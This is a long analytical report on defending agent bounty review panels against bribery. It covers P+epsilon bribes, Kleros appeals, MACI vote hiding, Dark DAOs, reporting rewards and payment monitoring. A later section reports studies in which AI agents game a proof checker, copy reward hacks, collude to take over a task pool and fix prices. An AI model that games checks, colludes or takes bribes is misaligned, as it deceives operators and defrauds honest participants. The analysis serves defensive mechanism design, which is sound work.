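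Suppose a panel judges a worthless fix submitted for the $200 bounty, and each voter in the majority earns $10. If everyone else votes to reject, a voter earns $10 by rejecting and nothing by approving. Honest voting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning no voter can gain by changing only its own vote. But unanimous approval is also an equilibrium, because a voter that rejects when everyone else approves earns nothing.

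In a queue where most work is good, voters could easily settle on approving everything. Lesaege and colleagues work out how large a deposit has to be to make lazy voting unprofitable. Suppose a careful voter picks the winning answer with probability *p*, and a lazy one who never looks at the work picks it with probability *t*. There are *M* voters, each earns an average fee of *f*, and those who lose forfeit a deposit *D* to those who win. If the others are careful, the lazy voter earns on average

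(*t* ÷ *p*)(*f* + *D*)(1 − (1 − *p*)^*M*) − *D*

Suppose a panel has three voters and a $10 fee, and careful voters are right 90% of the time. A voter who flips a coin then loses money if the deposit is above about $12.50. If a lazy voter can guess right 80% of the time, the deposit has to be about $79. If the lazy voter can guess right 90% of the time, no deposit is large enough to favor careful voters, because the lazy voter is right just as often and saves the $4 cost of checking. An operator should therefore use a panel only for disputed work, where the answer is harder to guess.

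### The P + epsilon attack

Buterin's *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015) describes a bribe, devised by Andrew Miller, that can corrupt such a vote for free. *P* is the reward for voting with the majority, and epsilon (*ε*) is a small extra amount. The briber promises *P* + *ε* to everyone who votes for the false answer, but only if that answer loses. With a $10 reward and a $1 extra, the payoffs for judging the worthless fix are:

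| What the majority does | Vote to reject | Vote to approve, no bribe | Vote to approve, with the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects | $10 (*P*) | $0 | $11 (*P* + *ε*) |
| Approves | $0 | $10 (*P*) | $10 (*P*) |

Approving the fix earns a voter $1 more than rejecting it if the panel rejects the fix, and $10 more if the panel approves. If all the voters reason this way, they approve the fix and the briber owes nothing, but someone bribing a single reviewer has to pay at least what the reviewer expects to lose.

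The one exception is when the other voters are evenly split, because the last voter then decides which side wins and earns $10 either way. A voter can rarely count on such a split in larger panels.

The attack requires a briber with enough money to keep its promise and voters who believe it will. Buterin suggests that the briber could make the promise credible with a smart contract, its own reputation or a trusted escrow service. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) includes working code for a simpler kind of bribe. Voters lock their coins in a contract that votes as the buyer wants, then returns the coins along with the bribe. *Trustless Consensus Manipulation Through Bribing Contracts* proposes using a contract to buy votes from the validators who keep Ethereum running.

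The briber can need little money. If a panel of three rejects the fix, at most one voter was on the losing side, so the briber owes at most $11. The maximum is $77 with 15 voters and $550 with 101.

### Deposits and counter-bribes

One defense against bribery is to make voters on the losing side forfeit a deposit. If a voter loses $100 by approving a fix that the panel rejects, the briber has to promise more than $110. Buterin credits Paul Sztorc with a version in which voters have more at stake when the vote is closer, up to the whole deposit when the panel splits almost evenly.

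If each voter deposits $100, a briber must be able to pay $111 to one voter on a panel of three, or a total of $777 to seven voters on a panel of 15. This stops bribers who can't raise the money. But a briber who can raise it still pays nothing if the attack succeeds, and the deposit gives honest voters more to fear, because they lose their $100 if the others give in.

Voters could also cooperate to take the bribe and still reject the fix. If 51 of 101 voters reject it and 50 approve, the 50 collect $11 each from the briber and the 51 earn their usual $10. Together they make $1,060, compared with $1,010 if everyone had rejected it. Buterin objects that each voter does better by always approving. At 51 to 50, nobody gains by switching from reject to approve, but at 52 to 49 a voter who switches earns $1 more. The plan therefore needs near-perfect coordination among voters who may not know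 each other.

Someone who wants an honest verdict, such as the poster, can offer a counter-bribe. Against the $11 offer, the poster could promise rejecting voters an extra $2 each if the panel rejects the fix and $11 each if it doesn't. A voter would then get $12 for rejecting and $11 for approving if the panel rejects the fix, or $11 for rejecting and $10 for approving if it doesn't. With 15 voters, this costs the poster $30 if everyone rejects the fix, while the briber pays nothing because nobody took its offer. If the briber raises its promise to $21, the poster has to pay $12 a vote, or $180, to protect a $200 bounty. A bidding war therefore favors the briber, as long as voters believe it has the money.

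### Appeals to larger panels

Buterin also considers letting each round of voting decide who gets paid for the previous one, so that a briber would have to corrupt every later round as well. But if the briber actually pays voters in one round far in the future, voters in all the earlier rounds will expect the false answer to win and have a reason to vote for it.

Kleros, a blockchain court, combines appeals with deposits. Under the rules Lesaege and colleagues described in 2021, would-be jurors lock up a token called PNK, and locking up more raises their chance of selection. A party who loses can appeal to a new panel with twice as many jurors plus one. In every round, jurors whose votes match the final result share the fees and the deposits that the other jurors lost.

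These payments make it expensive to bribe the early panels. Suppose all but one of the *M* jurors in a round approve the worthless fix, and a later panel overturns them. The juror who refused collects all the fees and all the lost deposits, which Kleros calls the "lone voice of reason" effect. To outbid that prospect, the briber has to promise every juror more than *M*(*f* + *D*), so it needs a reserve of about *M*²(*f* + *D*). With a $10 fee and a $100 deposit, the costs grow quickly:

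| Jurors on the panel | Fees for the round | Reserve the briber needs for the round |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $30 | $990 |
| 7 | $70 | $5,390 |
| 15 | $150 | $24,750 |
| 31 | $310 | $105,710 |

Appeals also become more expensive for honest parties, and the third costs $310 in fees, more than the bounty. Kleros lets outsiders pay a party's appeal fees in return for a share of the other side's stake if that party wins. Lesaege and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fully solve the problem. The two sides' funders together have to cover the jurors' fees, so funding an appeal is only worthwhile for both if they disagree considerably about who will win.

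A briber can avoid the growing reserve by offering money only to jurors in the final round, when no later panel can reward them for refusing. Jurors who expect an appeal have less reason to accept this offer. But Kleros limits the number of appeals, so jurors in the last possible round know that the offer applies to them.

Kleros's *Doges On Trial Curated List Observations Part 2* reports how human jurors responded to such bribes. In a pilot, jurors decided whether submitted pictures showed a "doge", the dog from an internet meme. Some submissions showed cats, and a smart contract offered P + epsilon bribes to jurors who voted "doge". Lesaege and colleagues describe these bribes as Kleros's own experiments, so the pilot doesn't show how often anyone tries to bribe a real panel.

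| Dispute and round | Votes for "doge" | Votes for "not doge" |
|---|---|---|
| Dispute 94, first two rounds, before the bribe contract existed | 1 | 8 |
| Dispute 94, next three rounds, bribe not guaranteed | 30 | 69 |
| Dispute 94, last round, bribe guaranteed | 24 | 98 |
| Six other disputes, bribe guaranteed | 9 | 32 |

Overall, about 20% of votes favored the briber when the bribe was guaranteed. In dispute 75, jurors accepted the cat as a doge in both rounds in which they were offered the bribe. A community member then appealed, and the next panel, which was offered no bribe, voted 14 to 0 to reject the cat. An appeal can undo a successful attack, but someone has to notice the result and pay for the appeal.

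Kleros calculated that the chance of a result this low was less than one in a million if half of the juror tokens favored taking the bribe. That overstates the certainty, because only 49 addresses had deposited tokens and some jurors voted many times. Of the ten jurors who voted at least twice on bribed cases, eight always voted the same way. Kleros acknowledges this problem and suggests treating the last round of dispute 94 as closer to a census of the pilot's jurors.

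Even if each voter has only a 20% chance of accepting a bribe, a small panel without deposits isn't safe. Suppose a worker who can't do the job spends $5 on junk and offers each of three voters the $11 deal. The panel approves the junk 10.4% of the time, and after paying any bribes owed, the worker makes an average of about $12 per attempt. With 15 voters, the worker loses about $37. With three voters and a $100 deposit, the worker has to promise each voter $111 and loses about $27.

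As with fake accounts, larger panels help only while corrupt voters are a minority. If 60% of voters accept the bribe, a panel of 15 decides in the briber's favor 79% of the time. Kleros says its appeals lead to the right answer if honest jurors hold most of the tokens, and argues that even selfish holders may refuse bribes because a corrupt court would make their tokens less valuable.

*Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that second argument. The paper is about bribing the miners who secure a blockchain, but its reasoning also applies to jurors. Suppose a juror would lose $500 if the attack succeeded. If the juror's own vote changes the chance of success by only one percentage point, taking the bribe adds $5 to the juror's expected loss. Spreading votes among many small holders can therefore make a majority cheaper to buy.

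### Splitting the currency

In *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), Buterin points out that many such systems can resist attackers up to a certain size, but that an attacker large enough to succeed pays nothing. Lesaege and colleagues propose splitting, or "forking", the court's currency as a last resort. They base this on a similar mechanism in Augur, a blockchain prediction market.

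After the final appeal, every PNK holder would vote. Holders on the losing side could leave and form their own version of the court with its own tokens. Each could choose to leave only if holders of enough tokens, such as 40% of the total, supported it. In an honest disagreement, most people would probably stay together, but honest holders could abandon a court that an attacker had captured. Buyers would presumably value the honest version more, leaving bribed voters with tokens worth less, so a bribe would have to cover that loss as well.

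Splitting the currency wouldn't help the person who lost the case, because the majority's answer would still decide who gets the disputed money. In 2021 it was only a proposal, though members could have copied the court and split off informally. A split is also out of proportion for a $200 bounty, and it only works if voters hold a token whose value depends on the court. If reviewers deposit USDC, there is no court currency to split.

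### Why a briber wants to see the vote

A voter can take a bribe and then vote honestly, so the buyer wants proof of the vote. Hacking Distributed gives three reasons why votes are hard to buy in ordinary elections: it is usually a crime, a secret ballot hides whether voters kept the deal, and voters can't be sure the buyer will pay. On a blockchain, a smart contract can check a public vote and pay for it automatically, and false names offer some protection from prosecution. *Perils of current DAO governance* (2024) adds that blockchain voting systems usually reveal votes during or after an election, and that voting power comes from tokens that are easy to transfer. DefiLlama describes LobbyFi and Event Horizon as platforms for buying votes on how blockchain organizations are run.

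Kleros can seal votes until a deadline. Each juror first submits a single hash computed from their vote, a secret random number and their address. After the deadline, the juror reveals the vote and the number, and the contract checks them against the hash. This makes it harder for jurors to copy one another, but it doesn't stop them from proving their votes to a buyer.

Once the votes are revealed, the buyer can see how each juror voted. Before the deadline, a juror can prove their vote by sending the buyer the secret number, or by giving a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the vote without revealing the number. The juror can also lock up money in a contract that destroys it if they don't vote as promised. According to *Cryptoeconomics in Kleros*, this kind of contract also gets around penalties for revealing votes early.

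A harder problem, which Lesaege and colleagues point out, is that payments can show how someone voted. If the panel rejects the fix and a voter doesn't receive $10, that voter must have approved it or failed to vote. This makes it hard to hide votes while paying only the majority. An operator can pay everyone the same fee, but then voters lose the incentive to agree. It can also combine each voter's payments for many votes, which hides individual votes but still shows how often each voter was in the majority.

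Some bribes don't require proof of how anyone voted. A worker could promise each voter $30 if the panel approves its bad work, regardless of how each one votes. Suppose a voter on a panel of three expects each of the others to approve bad work 10% of the time. Its own vote then decides the result 18% of the time, so approving raises its expected bribe by $5.40. On a panel of 15, the gain is about half a cent. Secret votes and large panels are a strong defense against promises like this.

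A bet on the outcome creates a similar incentive, and voters have bet on disputes they helped decide. UMA is a system whose token holders vote on disputed results for Polymarket, a prediction market. Barron's (2026) examined a random sample of 50 Polymarket predictions that UMA votes had settled over four months. In 36 of them, at least one UMA voter had an active bet on the result, and all of these voters voted in line with their bets. Chepkova (2026), in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*, reports that the Wall Street Journal found a similar overlap between voters and bettors.

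This is a serious conflict of interest, but it doesn't prove that the bets changed any votes, because someone who honestly expects "No" to be right would bet and vote the same way. The vote count doesn't settle the question either. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026) reports that 98.6% of the voting power supported "No" in a June 2026 dispute over whether the company Strategy would sell bitcoin. Voters who try to match one another can produce a near-unanimous result whether the answer is true or false.

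A large token holder may not need to buy anyone else's vote. Web3 Is Going Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* describes a $7 million market on whether Ukraine would accept a proposed mineral deal with the United States. The market resolved to "Yes" even though the two countries had not reached an agreement, and a holder with many UMA tokens swung the vote to keep that result.

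### Hiding votes with MACI

In 2019, Buterin proposed Minimal Anti-Collusion Infrastructure (MACI), which makes proof of a vote unreliable by letting voters secretly change their keys. As *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure* explains it, a vote has five steps:

1. A smart contract keeps a register of voters' public keys. Existing participants should support admitting a key only if it belongs to a legitimate voter who personally controls the matching private key. Each voter also pays a deposit, which anyone who gets hold of the private key can take.
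2. A coordinator publishes a public key that voters use to encrypt their messages.
3. Voters post encrypted messages on the blockchain. A message can contain a vote or a new key for the voter, and the voter signs either kind with its current key.
4. After the deadline, the coordinator decrypts the messages in order, ignores any with an invalid signature, and applies the key changes and votes.
5. The coordinator publishes the result with a zero-knowledge proof that it followed these rules. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the individual votes, as PSE, the team that maintains MACI, explains.

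A reviewer that can change its signing key can cheat a briber. It changes from key A to key B and uses key B to sign a vote rejecting the fix. It then sends a vote to approve, signed with key A, and proves to the briber what that message contains. The coordinator ignores the second vote because key A no longer works. The briber sees a real message with the promised vote but can't tell whether it counted.

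Giving the briber the key doesn't solve this, because the reviewer can still try to change the key first. The proposal gives the briber a 50% chance of acting first. The reviewer also takes a risk, since the briber could use the key to take the reviewer's deposit.

Participants in the online discussion of the proposal found ways a voter could still prove its vote to a briber. The first person to post a message can prove that no key change came earlier. If that person votes and then switches to an unusable key, the briber knows that the vote is final. Suggested fixes are to have everyone's software change keys at the start or to let the coordinator receive key changes before voting opens. A voter who later publicly withdraws its deposit with the original key could also prove that it never changed keys, so deposit withdrawals need the same protection as votes.

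MACI depends on an honest coordinator to keep votes secret. A dishonest one can't alter or censor votes, according to PSE, but it can read them all and tell a briber who voted as promised. An operator that uses MACI therefore has to treat the coordinator as a possible target for bribes. Only the coordinator can decrypt the votes, so the escrow also needs a rule for what happens if the coordinator doesn't produce a result.

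One option in the discussion is to remove the coordinator by having voters publish their secrets after the vote, but a briber could wait for them to do so. Another is to divide the coordinator's job among several parties, so that a briber would need to corrupt more than one. *Adding anonymization to MACI* proposes protecting voters' privacy even from a dishonest coordinator, but preventing collusion would still depend on the coordinator. MACI also assumes that each member has only one voting key. Otherwise, one party could fill the panel with its own accounts and would not need to buy votes.

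### Selling a key through trusted hardware

Hacking Distributed describes a way for voters to sell their votes without either side having to trust the other. A decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) is a group that runs through smart contracts. A "Dark DAO" is a hidden group that buys votes through trusted hardware, such as Intel's SGX, which can prove which program it is running while keeping the program's data secret.

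A voter who joins the vote-buying group keeps its key in a special wallet inside the hardware. The voter can still spend its own money, but the wallet votes as the buyer wants. The hardware proves to the buyer that the wallet will vote this way, and the buyer's hardware proves to the voter that payment will follow. Outsiders can't tell how many voters have joined. The group can wait until it has enough votes before acting, so a failed attempt may leave no trace.

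This attack defeats MACI's protection because the wallet can block a key change unless the briber knows the new key. The voter can then no longer cheat the briber, even if the coordinator is honest. *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure* lists this attack among the problems it doesn't solve.

In 2018, Dark DAOs still faced practical obstacles. Intel would have had to license the software, and hardware flaws could have exposed its secrets. Hacking Distributed predicted that other hardware would remove the need for Intel. Researchers have since built a working Dark DAO prototype that targets votes on Ethereum.

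Hacking Distributed argues that the only defense is more trusted hardware, which would prove during registration that voters have seen their own keys. The MACI proposal suggests an in-person check. The voter splits their private key into two numbers that sum to it, publishes a matching public value for each, and seals the numbers in separate envelopes. A verifier chooses one envelope to open, then checks that the number inside matches its public value and that the two public values sum to the voter's registered key. A voter who knows only one of the numbers fails half the time, so ten checks with fresh splits would catch all but about 1 in 1,000 such voters. Meeting every voter in person would be expensive for a market that handles small bounties.

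### When the voters are AI agents

Two of Kleros's explanations for why human jurors refused its bribes may not apply to AI agents. Kleros suggests its early jurors wanted the project to succeed, and that working out why the bribe was safe took too much effort. A language model can read a bribe contract in seconds, so the effort is probably less of an obstacle. An operator can test this by including P + epsilon offers among its planted bribes, with the payoff table in only some of them. Several jurors also said the bribes were too small, which is another reason to vary the amount.

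Because copies of one model may respond alike to a bribe, a panel of them could be much easier to corrupt. In the extreme case, they all accept or all refuse. If there is a 20% chance that they all accept the worker's $11 offer, the worker makes $35 per attempt on average, whether the panel has 3 voters or 15. Adding deposits doesn't change this, because the worker owes nothing when everyone refuses or everyone accepts.

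Agents' wallets can also conflict with MACI's rule that voters control their own keys. Coinbase's agent wallets, for example, keep the key on Coinbase's systems, so a reviewer who votes from one may be unable to produce the key on request. An operator that wants MACI's protection would have to require a separate voting key that the reviewer's owner can read and change.

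## Rewarding those who report a bribe

Neither side can enforce a bribe in court. If the worker pays $30 in advance, the reviewer can keep the money and still reject the worthless fix, which also avoids the risk of losing its deposit. If the worker promises to pay afterwards, it can collect the $200 and send nothing. Either can also report the other. Partners who expect to deal again have a reason to keep their word, but if they deal only once, one side has to go first and trust a party that is already breaking the rules. An operator can make that trust riskier by rewarding whoever reports the deal.

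### How a contract can enforce a bribe

A smart contract can remove the need for the worker and the reviewer to trust each other. Verdicts under ERC-8183 are public, so the worker can lock $30 in a separate contract that pays the reviewer if the job becomes Completed and returns the money if it becomes Rejected or Expired. The reviewer can read the code before deciding. This is an inference from how the standard works, but the scheme requires nothing beyond what the vote-buying contracts described earlier use.

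Dong, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality*, wrote a contract of this kind to defeat it. They considered a cloud computing client who pays two providers to do the same calculation and compares the answers. If both send the same wrong answer, the client accepts it. The researchers designed three contracts and ran them on Ethereum, where each cost less than $1 in fees.

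The Prisoner's contract gives each of the two providers a reason to betray the other. Suppose each earns $10 for a calculation that costs it $4, and puts down a $100 deposit. If their answers differ, an arbiter repeats the calculation for $25. A provider that sent a wrong answer loses its deposit, and an honest one receives its partner's deposit minus the arbiter's fee, a bonus of $75. If both skip the calculation and send the same wrong answer, each makes $10 instead of $6. But a provider that expects its partner to send the wrong answer can make $81 by sending the right one. Honesty is the better choice whatever the partner does, provided the deposit exceeds the cost of the calculation plus the arbiter's fee, which total $29 here.

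The Colluder's contract repairs the providers' trust. The leader, who proposes the collusion, pays the follower a bribe of $3, which has to be less than the $4 the leader saves by not calculating. Both also lock up a second deposit, and a provider that breaks the deal forfeits it to the other. If *w* is the fee, *c* the cost of the calculation, *d* the first deposit, *h* the arbiter's fee and *b* the bribe, the second deposit has to exceed

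(*w* − *c* + *d* − *h*) + *d* − *b*

With these numbers, that is $178. If each locks up $200, breaking the deal no longer pays.

The client offers the Traitor's contract to the first provider that reports the collusion, without trying to outbid the leader. The follower still sends the agreed wrong answer, so it keeps its second deposit and the bribe, but it privately gives the client the right answer. The client then calls the arbiter, who finds that both public answers are wrong. Both providers lose their $100, but the client reimburses the follower and adds a reward. The table gives each provider's profit, with the leader's first.

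| Answers sent publicly | Prisoner's contract alone | With the Colluder's contract | The follower also reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | $6, $6 | $6, $6 | $6, −$19 |
| Both wrong, as agreed | $10, $10 | $7, $13 | −$103, $84 |
| Leader wrong, follower right | −$100, $81 | $100, −$119 | $100, −$119 |
| Leader right, follower wrong | $81, −$100 | −$122, $103 | −$122, $109 |

The follower makes $84 by reporting and $13 by staying loyal. A leader that foresees this never proposes the deal, and both providers do the calculation honestly for $6. If they collude anyway, the deposits cover almost all of the cost, and the client spends $10 in total for one correct answer.

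The follower has to wait until the leader has signed the Colluder's contract, then report to the client, and only then sign it too. If it reports before the leader signs and the leader backs out, the arbiter finds no cheating and the follower loses $25, the arbiter's fee. This penalty also deters a provider from inventing a collusion.

Dong and colleagues argue that another side contract can't help the colluders because, once the arbiter is involved, a provider's payoff depends only on whether it cheated. That seems too strong, since the client's call to the arbiter is visible on the blockchain. The colluders could agree to destroy both $200 deposits if the client calls the arbiter after two matching answers, and the follower would then lose $116 by reporting. A client can make this clause risky for them by also calling the arbiter at random, since they could then lose both deposits even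 if nobody reported them.

### Using two reviewers

In a bounty queue, two reviewers could judge the same fix under the Prisoner's contract. A reviewer that rejects junk while its partner approves it would make $81, so a worker would have to promise each reviewer more than $71 for an approval, or more than $142 in all. A single reviewer with a 10% chance of exposure would accept $10. A worker that could do the job honestly would pay at most $75, which is too little to bribe the pair, but one that couldn't would pay up to $195. Stopping the second worker would take deposits of about $127. Dong's team did not model bribes from outsiders and suggested larger deposits as the remedy.

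Some of their other assumptions are harder to satisfy. The contracts need an arbiter who can repeat the task and always get the right answer. Another computer could do this for a calculation, but the arbiter for an illustration would be another reviewer making a subjective judgment, and the leader in the example would pay that arbiter up to $110 to find that nobody had cheated. The contracts also treat mistakes as cheating. If each reviewer honestly misjudges 5% of submissions, independently of the other, each forfeits $100 about once in 21 jobs.

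The model also assumes that a provider is unlikely to guess the right answer, but a reviewer has only two verdicts, and "approve" is usually right. If its partner approves everything, a reviewer that checks the work makes $6 on most jobs and $81 when it catches a bad one, while a reviewer that doesn't check makes $10 every time. Checking earns more only if more than about 5% of submissions are bad. Below that, both reviewers can stop checking without making a deal that one of them could report. And if one party owns both reviewers, neither has a reason to betray the other.

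### Forgiving one side of the deal

Competition authorities have long used the same idea. Under a leniency program, the first member of a cartel to confess escapes punishment, and later ones may get a reduced penalty. In 2016, the European Commission fined a group of truck makers €2.93 billion for coordinating prices. MAN had revealed the cartel and paid nothing, which saved it about €1.2 billion, according to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026). Unlike the Traitor's contract, this kind of leniency only cancels a penalty, so it has little effect on a firm that doesn't expect to be caught.

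In 2011, the economist Kaushik Basu proposed making it legal to pay what he called harassment bribes, which people pay for something they are already entitled to. Taking such a bribe would remain a crime, and a convicted official would have to return the money. *Letting the Briber Go Free* (2014), a laboratory experiment by Klaus Abbink and colleagues, found that this approach could reduce officials' demands considerably, but that it worked less well when officials could retaliate or when the payer had little to gain from reporting.

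Basu's rule suits the case where the reviewer demands $75 to approve good work. The worker will keep quiet if the operator punishes both sides, but if the operator spares the worker and returns the $75, the worker can pay, collect its bounty and then report the demand. However, the same immunity would let a worker pay $30 to get junk approved, collect the $200, then report the reviewer and get its $30 back. The operator therefore has to re-check the work before it forgives anyone. It can return the payment if the work is good, but if the work is bad, it should spare the worker only if the worker reported the bribe before receiving the bounty.

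Some evidence suggests that retaliation also matters to AI agents. In *Breaking the Secret*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated ten language-model agents that could collude to take over a shared pool of tasks. Each agent put down a deposit, and one that anonymously reported its partners received their deposits. With a deposit worth ten tasks, 63% of agents running DeepSeek colluded. When reports were not anonymous, 85% did, which the researchers attribute to fear of retaliation. Removing the reward also increased collusion, from 53% to 67% among agents running GPT with a deposit worth five tasks.

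Their system hides the reporter among all ten agents, so an outsider has a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly. The colluders can guess more accurately because they know who was in on the plan. When one worker bribes one reviewer, anonymity protects neither from the other. An operator can instead limit the opportunities for revenge by assigning reviewers at random. With a pool of 20, a worker that reports a reviewer has a 5% chance of getting the same one for its next job.

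### Agents that reported without a reward

Google DeepMind has tested what agents do when they see others cheat and nobody pays them to report it. According to a news report on the study, *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026), 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on 71 mathematical problems. They wrote their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Their instructions required genuine proofs and prohibited attempts to get around the checker. The first accepted proof closed a problem to all other agents.

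One agent discovered that it could redefine mathematical symbols inside its submission, which turned a hard theorem into a trivial one that the checker still accepted. Accepted proofs went automatically into a shared library, where other agents could read the trick, and some passed it on in private messages. The trick spread in about 27 minutes. By then the agents had solved 37 problems honestly, and agents cheated on the other 34.

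More agents reported the exploit or warned others (about 24%) than used it (about 14%). About 9% used it from the start, and another 5% took it up after first following the rules. The remaining 62% or so never noticed it. One agent that spoke up had found the exploit after losing a hard problem. It warned other agents, filed bug reports and stopped working until somebody fixed the system. Another tested the exploit and raised it on the public board. Several proposed better checks.

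The reports achieved nothing during the run because the agents had no power to remove a false proof, reopen a problem or punish anyone, and nobody was monitoring the channel for complaints. The experiment was also about cheating, not bribery. An honest agent had its own reason to complain because it lost problems to the cheats, whereas a reviewer offered $30 gains by keeping quiet. In OpenAI's July incident, about 700 agents joined an attack that others could see them planning. *Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (Casheekar and Tangirala, 2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, found no agent that tried to alert a human in the transcripts it reviewed.

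The reports in DeepMind's run may also have come too late. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that correct code would always fail, and prohibited them from writing code just to pass it. The agents could see a teammate's cheat and an honest agent's warning about it. After the warning, 20% of them cheated when the teammate's cheat carried no label, and 82% did when the system had marked it as accepted. In a comparison without warnings, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents were also told that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. An operator should therefore act on a report before paying out on the verdict, and tell other participants when it overturns a verdict.

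Models also differ in their willingness to report, which makes it worth recording in tests with planted offers. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's trials where it could see a cheat that had been accepted, while most of the OpenAI agents copied the cheat.

Fining agents that stay silent, instead of rewarding those that report, may not change a team that has already learned to keep quiet. In Casheekar and Tangirala's model, a team earns a shared reward for unsafe work unless one of the agents that witness it reports it. Suppose four copies of one model witness a task worth $100 to the team, and silence costs them a total of $150 in expected fines. They would do better if they all reported. But if each starts reporting 1% of the time, the team loses about $4 in rewards and saves only $1.50 in fines, so training pushes them back towards silence. The expected fines would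 have to exceed $400 for training to push them towards reporting.

The researchers also trained small neural networks that had already learned to stay silent. The target was almost no unsafe work, with most legitimate work still done. None of 48 runs reached it when all the agents shared one network and acted independently, while 9 of 48 did when agents that witnessed the same task had separate networks. These results apply to agents still learning from a shared reward, which an operator can avoid by not paying reviewers as a team.

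### How large the reward can be

A reward for reporting bribes also gives reviewers a reason to invent them. Suppose each worker's account must put down a $40 stake, which it forfeits if it offers a bribe, and the operator pays $50 for each report. A reviewer can open a worker's account, send itself a $30 bribe and report it. The $30 moves between the reviewer's own wallets, so the reviewer loses only the $40 stake, collects $50 and makes $10 each time it repeats the scheme. The evidence will look convincing because the account really did send the bribe.

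The reward must therefore be less than the deposit the accused account forfeits. With a $32 reward, the owner of an invented briber loses $8 each time. This limit also deals with a problem that Idowu and colleagues raise, in which agents take turns colluding and reporting one another to collect rewards. The limit applies to the total rewards for one deposit, so the operator should pay only the first valid report. Liu, Chen and colleagues assume that each agent is independent. In their system, the reward equals the accused agents' full deposits, so a party that owned every account would break even.

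A $32 reward won't persuade a reviewer to report every bribe. If the reviewer has to give up the bribe when it reports, and accepting would bring $10 in expected losses, it will report offers below $42 and accept larger ones. To get it to report the $75 bribe that an able worker might offer, the reward has to be more than $65, and the worker's stake has to be larger than the reward. A worker that can't do the job might offer more, so the reward would have to be more than $185, which would require a stake nearly as large as the bounty.

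The operator could let the reviewer keep the bribe as well. Reporting would then always pay more than accepting, and a reviewer that bribed itself would gain nothing extra. But if the worker has locked the bribe in a contract that pays only on approval, the reviewer has to report first and then approve the junk with the operator's permission, much as the follower does under the Traitor's contract. The operator also has to withhold the $200. A careful worker could respond by making the bribe payable only after its own bounty arrives, which would leave the reviewer with only the reward.

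The limit doesn't protect an innocent worker, because its stake isn't the reviewer's money. Liu, Chen and colleagues require a deposit from the reporter, who loses it if the report fails. With a reward *R*, a reporting deposit *F* and a chance *p* that the operator believes a false accusation, lying pays if

*p* > *F* ÷ (*R* + *F*)

With a $32 reward and a $25 deposit, a false report breaks even if it has a 44% chance of being believed. With a $100 deposit, it needs a 76% chance. But the larger deposit discourages true reports too. A reviewer that did receive an offer, and thinks it has a 60% chance of being believed, would gain $9 on average with the smaller deposit and lose $21 with the larger one.

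Better evidence helps honest reporters without making false reports more attractive. In Liu, Chen and colleagues' system, the manager tests a report by watching whether the accused agents then behave as described. An operator can't test a report this way if the bribe has already been paid. The operator can instead require a message signed with the accused account's key, since anyone can send a reviewer $30 from a new wallet and blame a rival. It should also re-check the submission and pay no reward if the work is good. Otherwise, a reviewer could demand $30 from an honest worker, report the payment as a bribe and collect part of the worker's stake.

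## Monitoring payments, messages and outcomes

A bribe can benefit both sides, so often nobody will report it. The operator therefore has to look for signs of bribery in its own records, where it can check payments between participants, their messages to each other, and the verdicts.

| Record | What may point to a bribe | Innocent explanations | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | A transfer near a verdict, money that flows in a circle, or a common source of funding | A data purchase, a refund, or customers of one exchange | Favors, computing time and payments made elsewhere |
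| Messages | An offer of something valuable, or a condition such as "once you approve" | Haggling over a legitimate fee, or a rival posing as the worker | Deals made elsewhere, and habits that need no deal |
| Outcomes | A reviewer who approves one worker unusually often, or whose approvals re-checks overturn | A good worker, or a careless reviewer | Bribes for verdicts that were correct anyway |

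### Payments near a verdict

Agents that sell each other data will make many payments to each other, so a $30 transfer from a worker to its reviewer an hour before an approval may be innocent, even though it looks bad. If 2% of honest reviews happen to have a payment between the two parties within a day of the verdict, 10,000 honest reviews will include about 200 such coincidences.

The operator can rule out many suspected bribes between a worker and its reviewer by checking how the two trade at other times. If the worker buys the reviewer's data every day, one more purchase is weak evidence of a bribe. If the worker buys only when the reviewer is judging its work, or pays far more than other customers, the operator has reason to investigate.

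If money goes from the poster to the worker, then to the reviewer, and back to the poster, all three may have the same owner. A shared funding source is a weaker sign of common ownership, as the ERC-8004 reviewer measurements showed.

Some payments never appear individually on a blockchain. Mao and colleagues describe the Machine Payments Protocol, from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo. An agent using it can put money into a payment channel and then spend it through signed vouchers exchanged off the blockchain. An operator who wants to see each payment would have to require participants to keep the vouchers.

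### What changed when sellers could talk

Messages can show what a payment is for. "$30 for the dataset" may be an ordinary purchase, but "$30 once you approve" ties the money to the verdict. Agents can also behave differently when they are able to exchange messages.

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), five AI buyers and five AI sellers traded metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost sellers $80 and was worth $100 to buyers, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. Each round, the market matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and each pair traded at the midpoint. In the basic version, all the agents ran GPT-4.1 and each seller could send the other sellers one message per round.

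| Condition | Average trade price | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic version, with messages | $90.52 | $88.06 to $92.87 |
| No messages | $87.71 | $86.18 to $89.69 |
| Basic version with oversight | $86.24 | $85.15 to $87.30 |
| Basic version with pressure for profit | $96.26 | $95.84 to $96.60 |
| Oversight and pressure together | $96.16 | $95.65 to $96.55 |
| Mixed buyers, all sellers GPT-4.1 | $91.44 | $89.57 to $93.22 |
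| Mixed buyers, three GPT-4.1 and two Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers | $89.37 | $87.82 to $90.97 |
| Mixed buyers, all sellers Claude 3.7 Sonnet | $88.63 | $86.33 to $90.97 |

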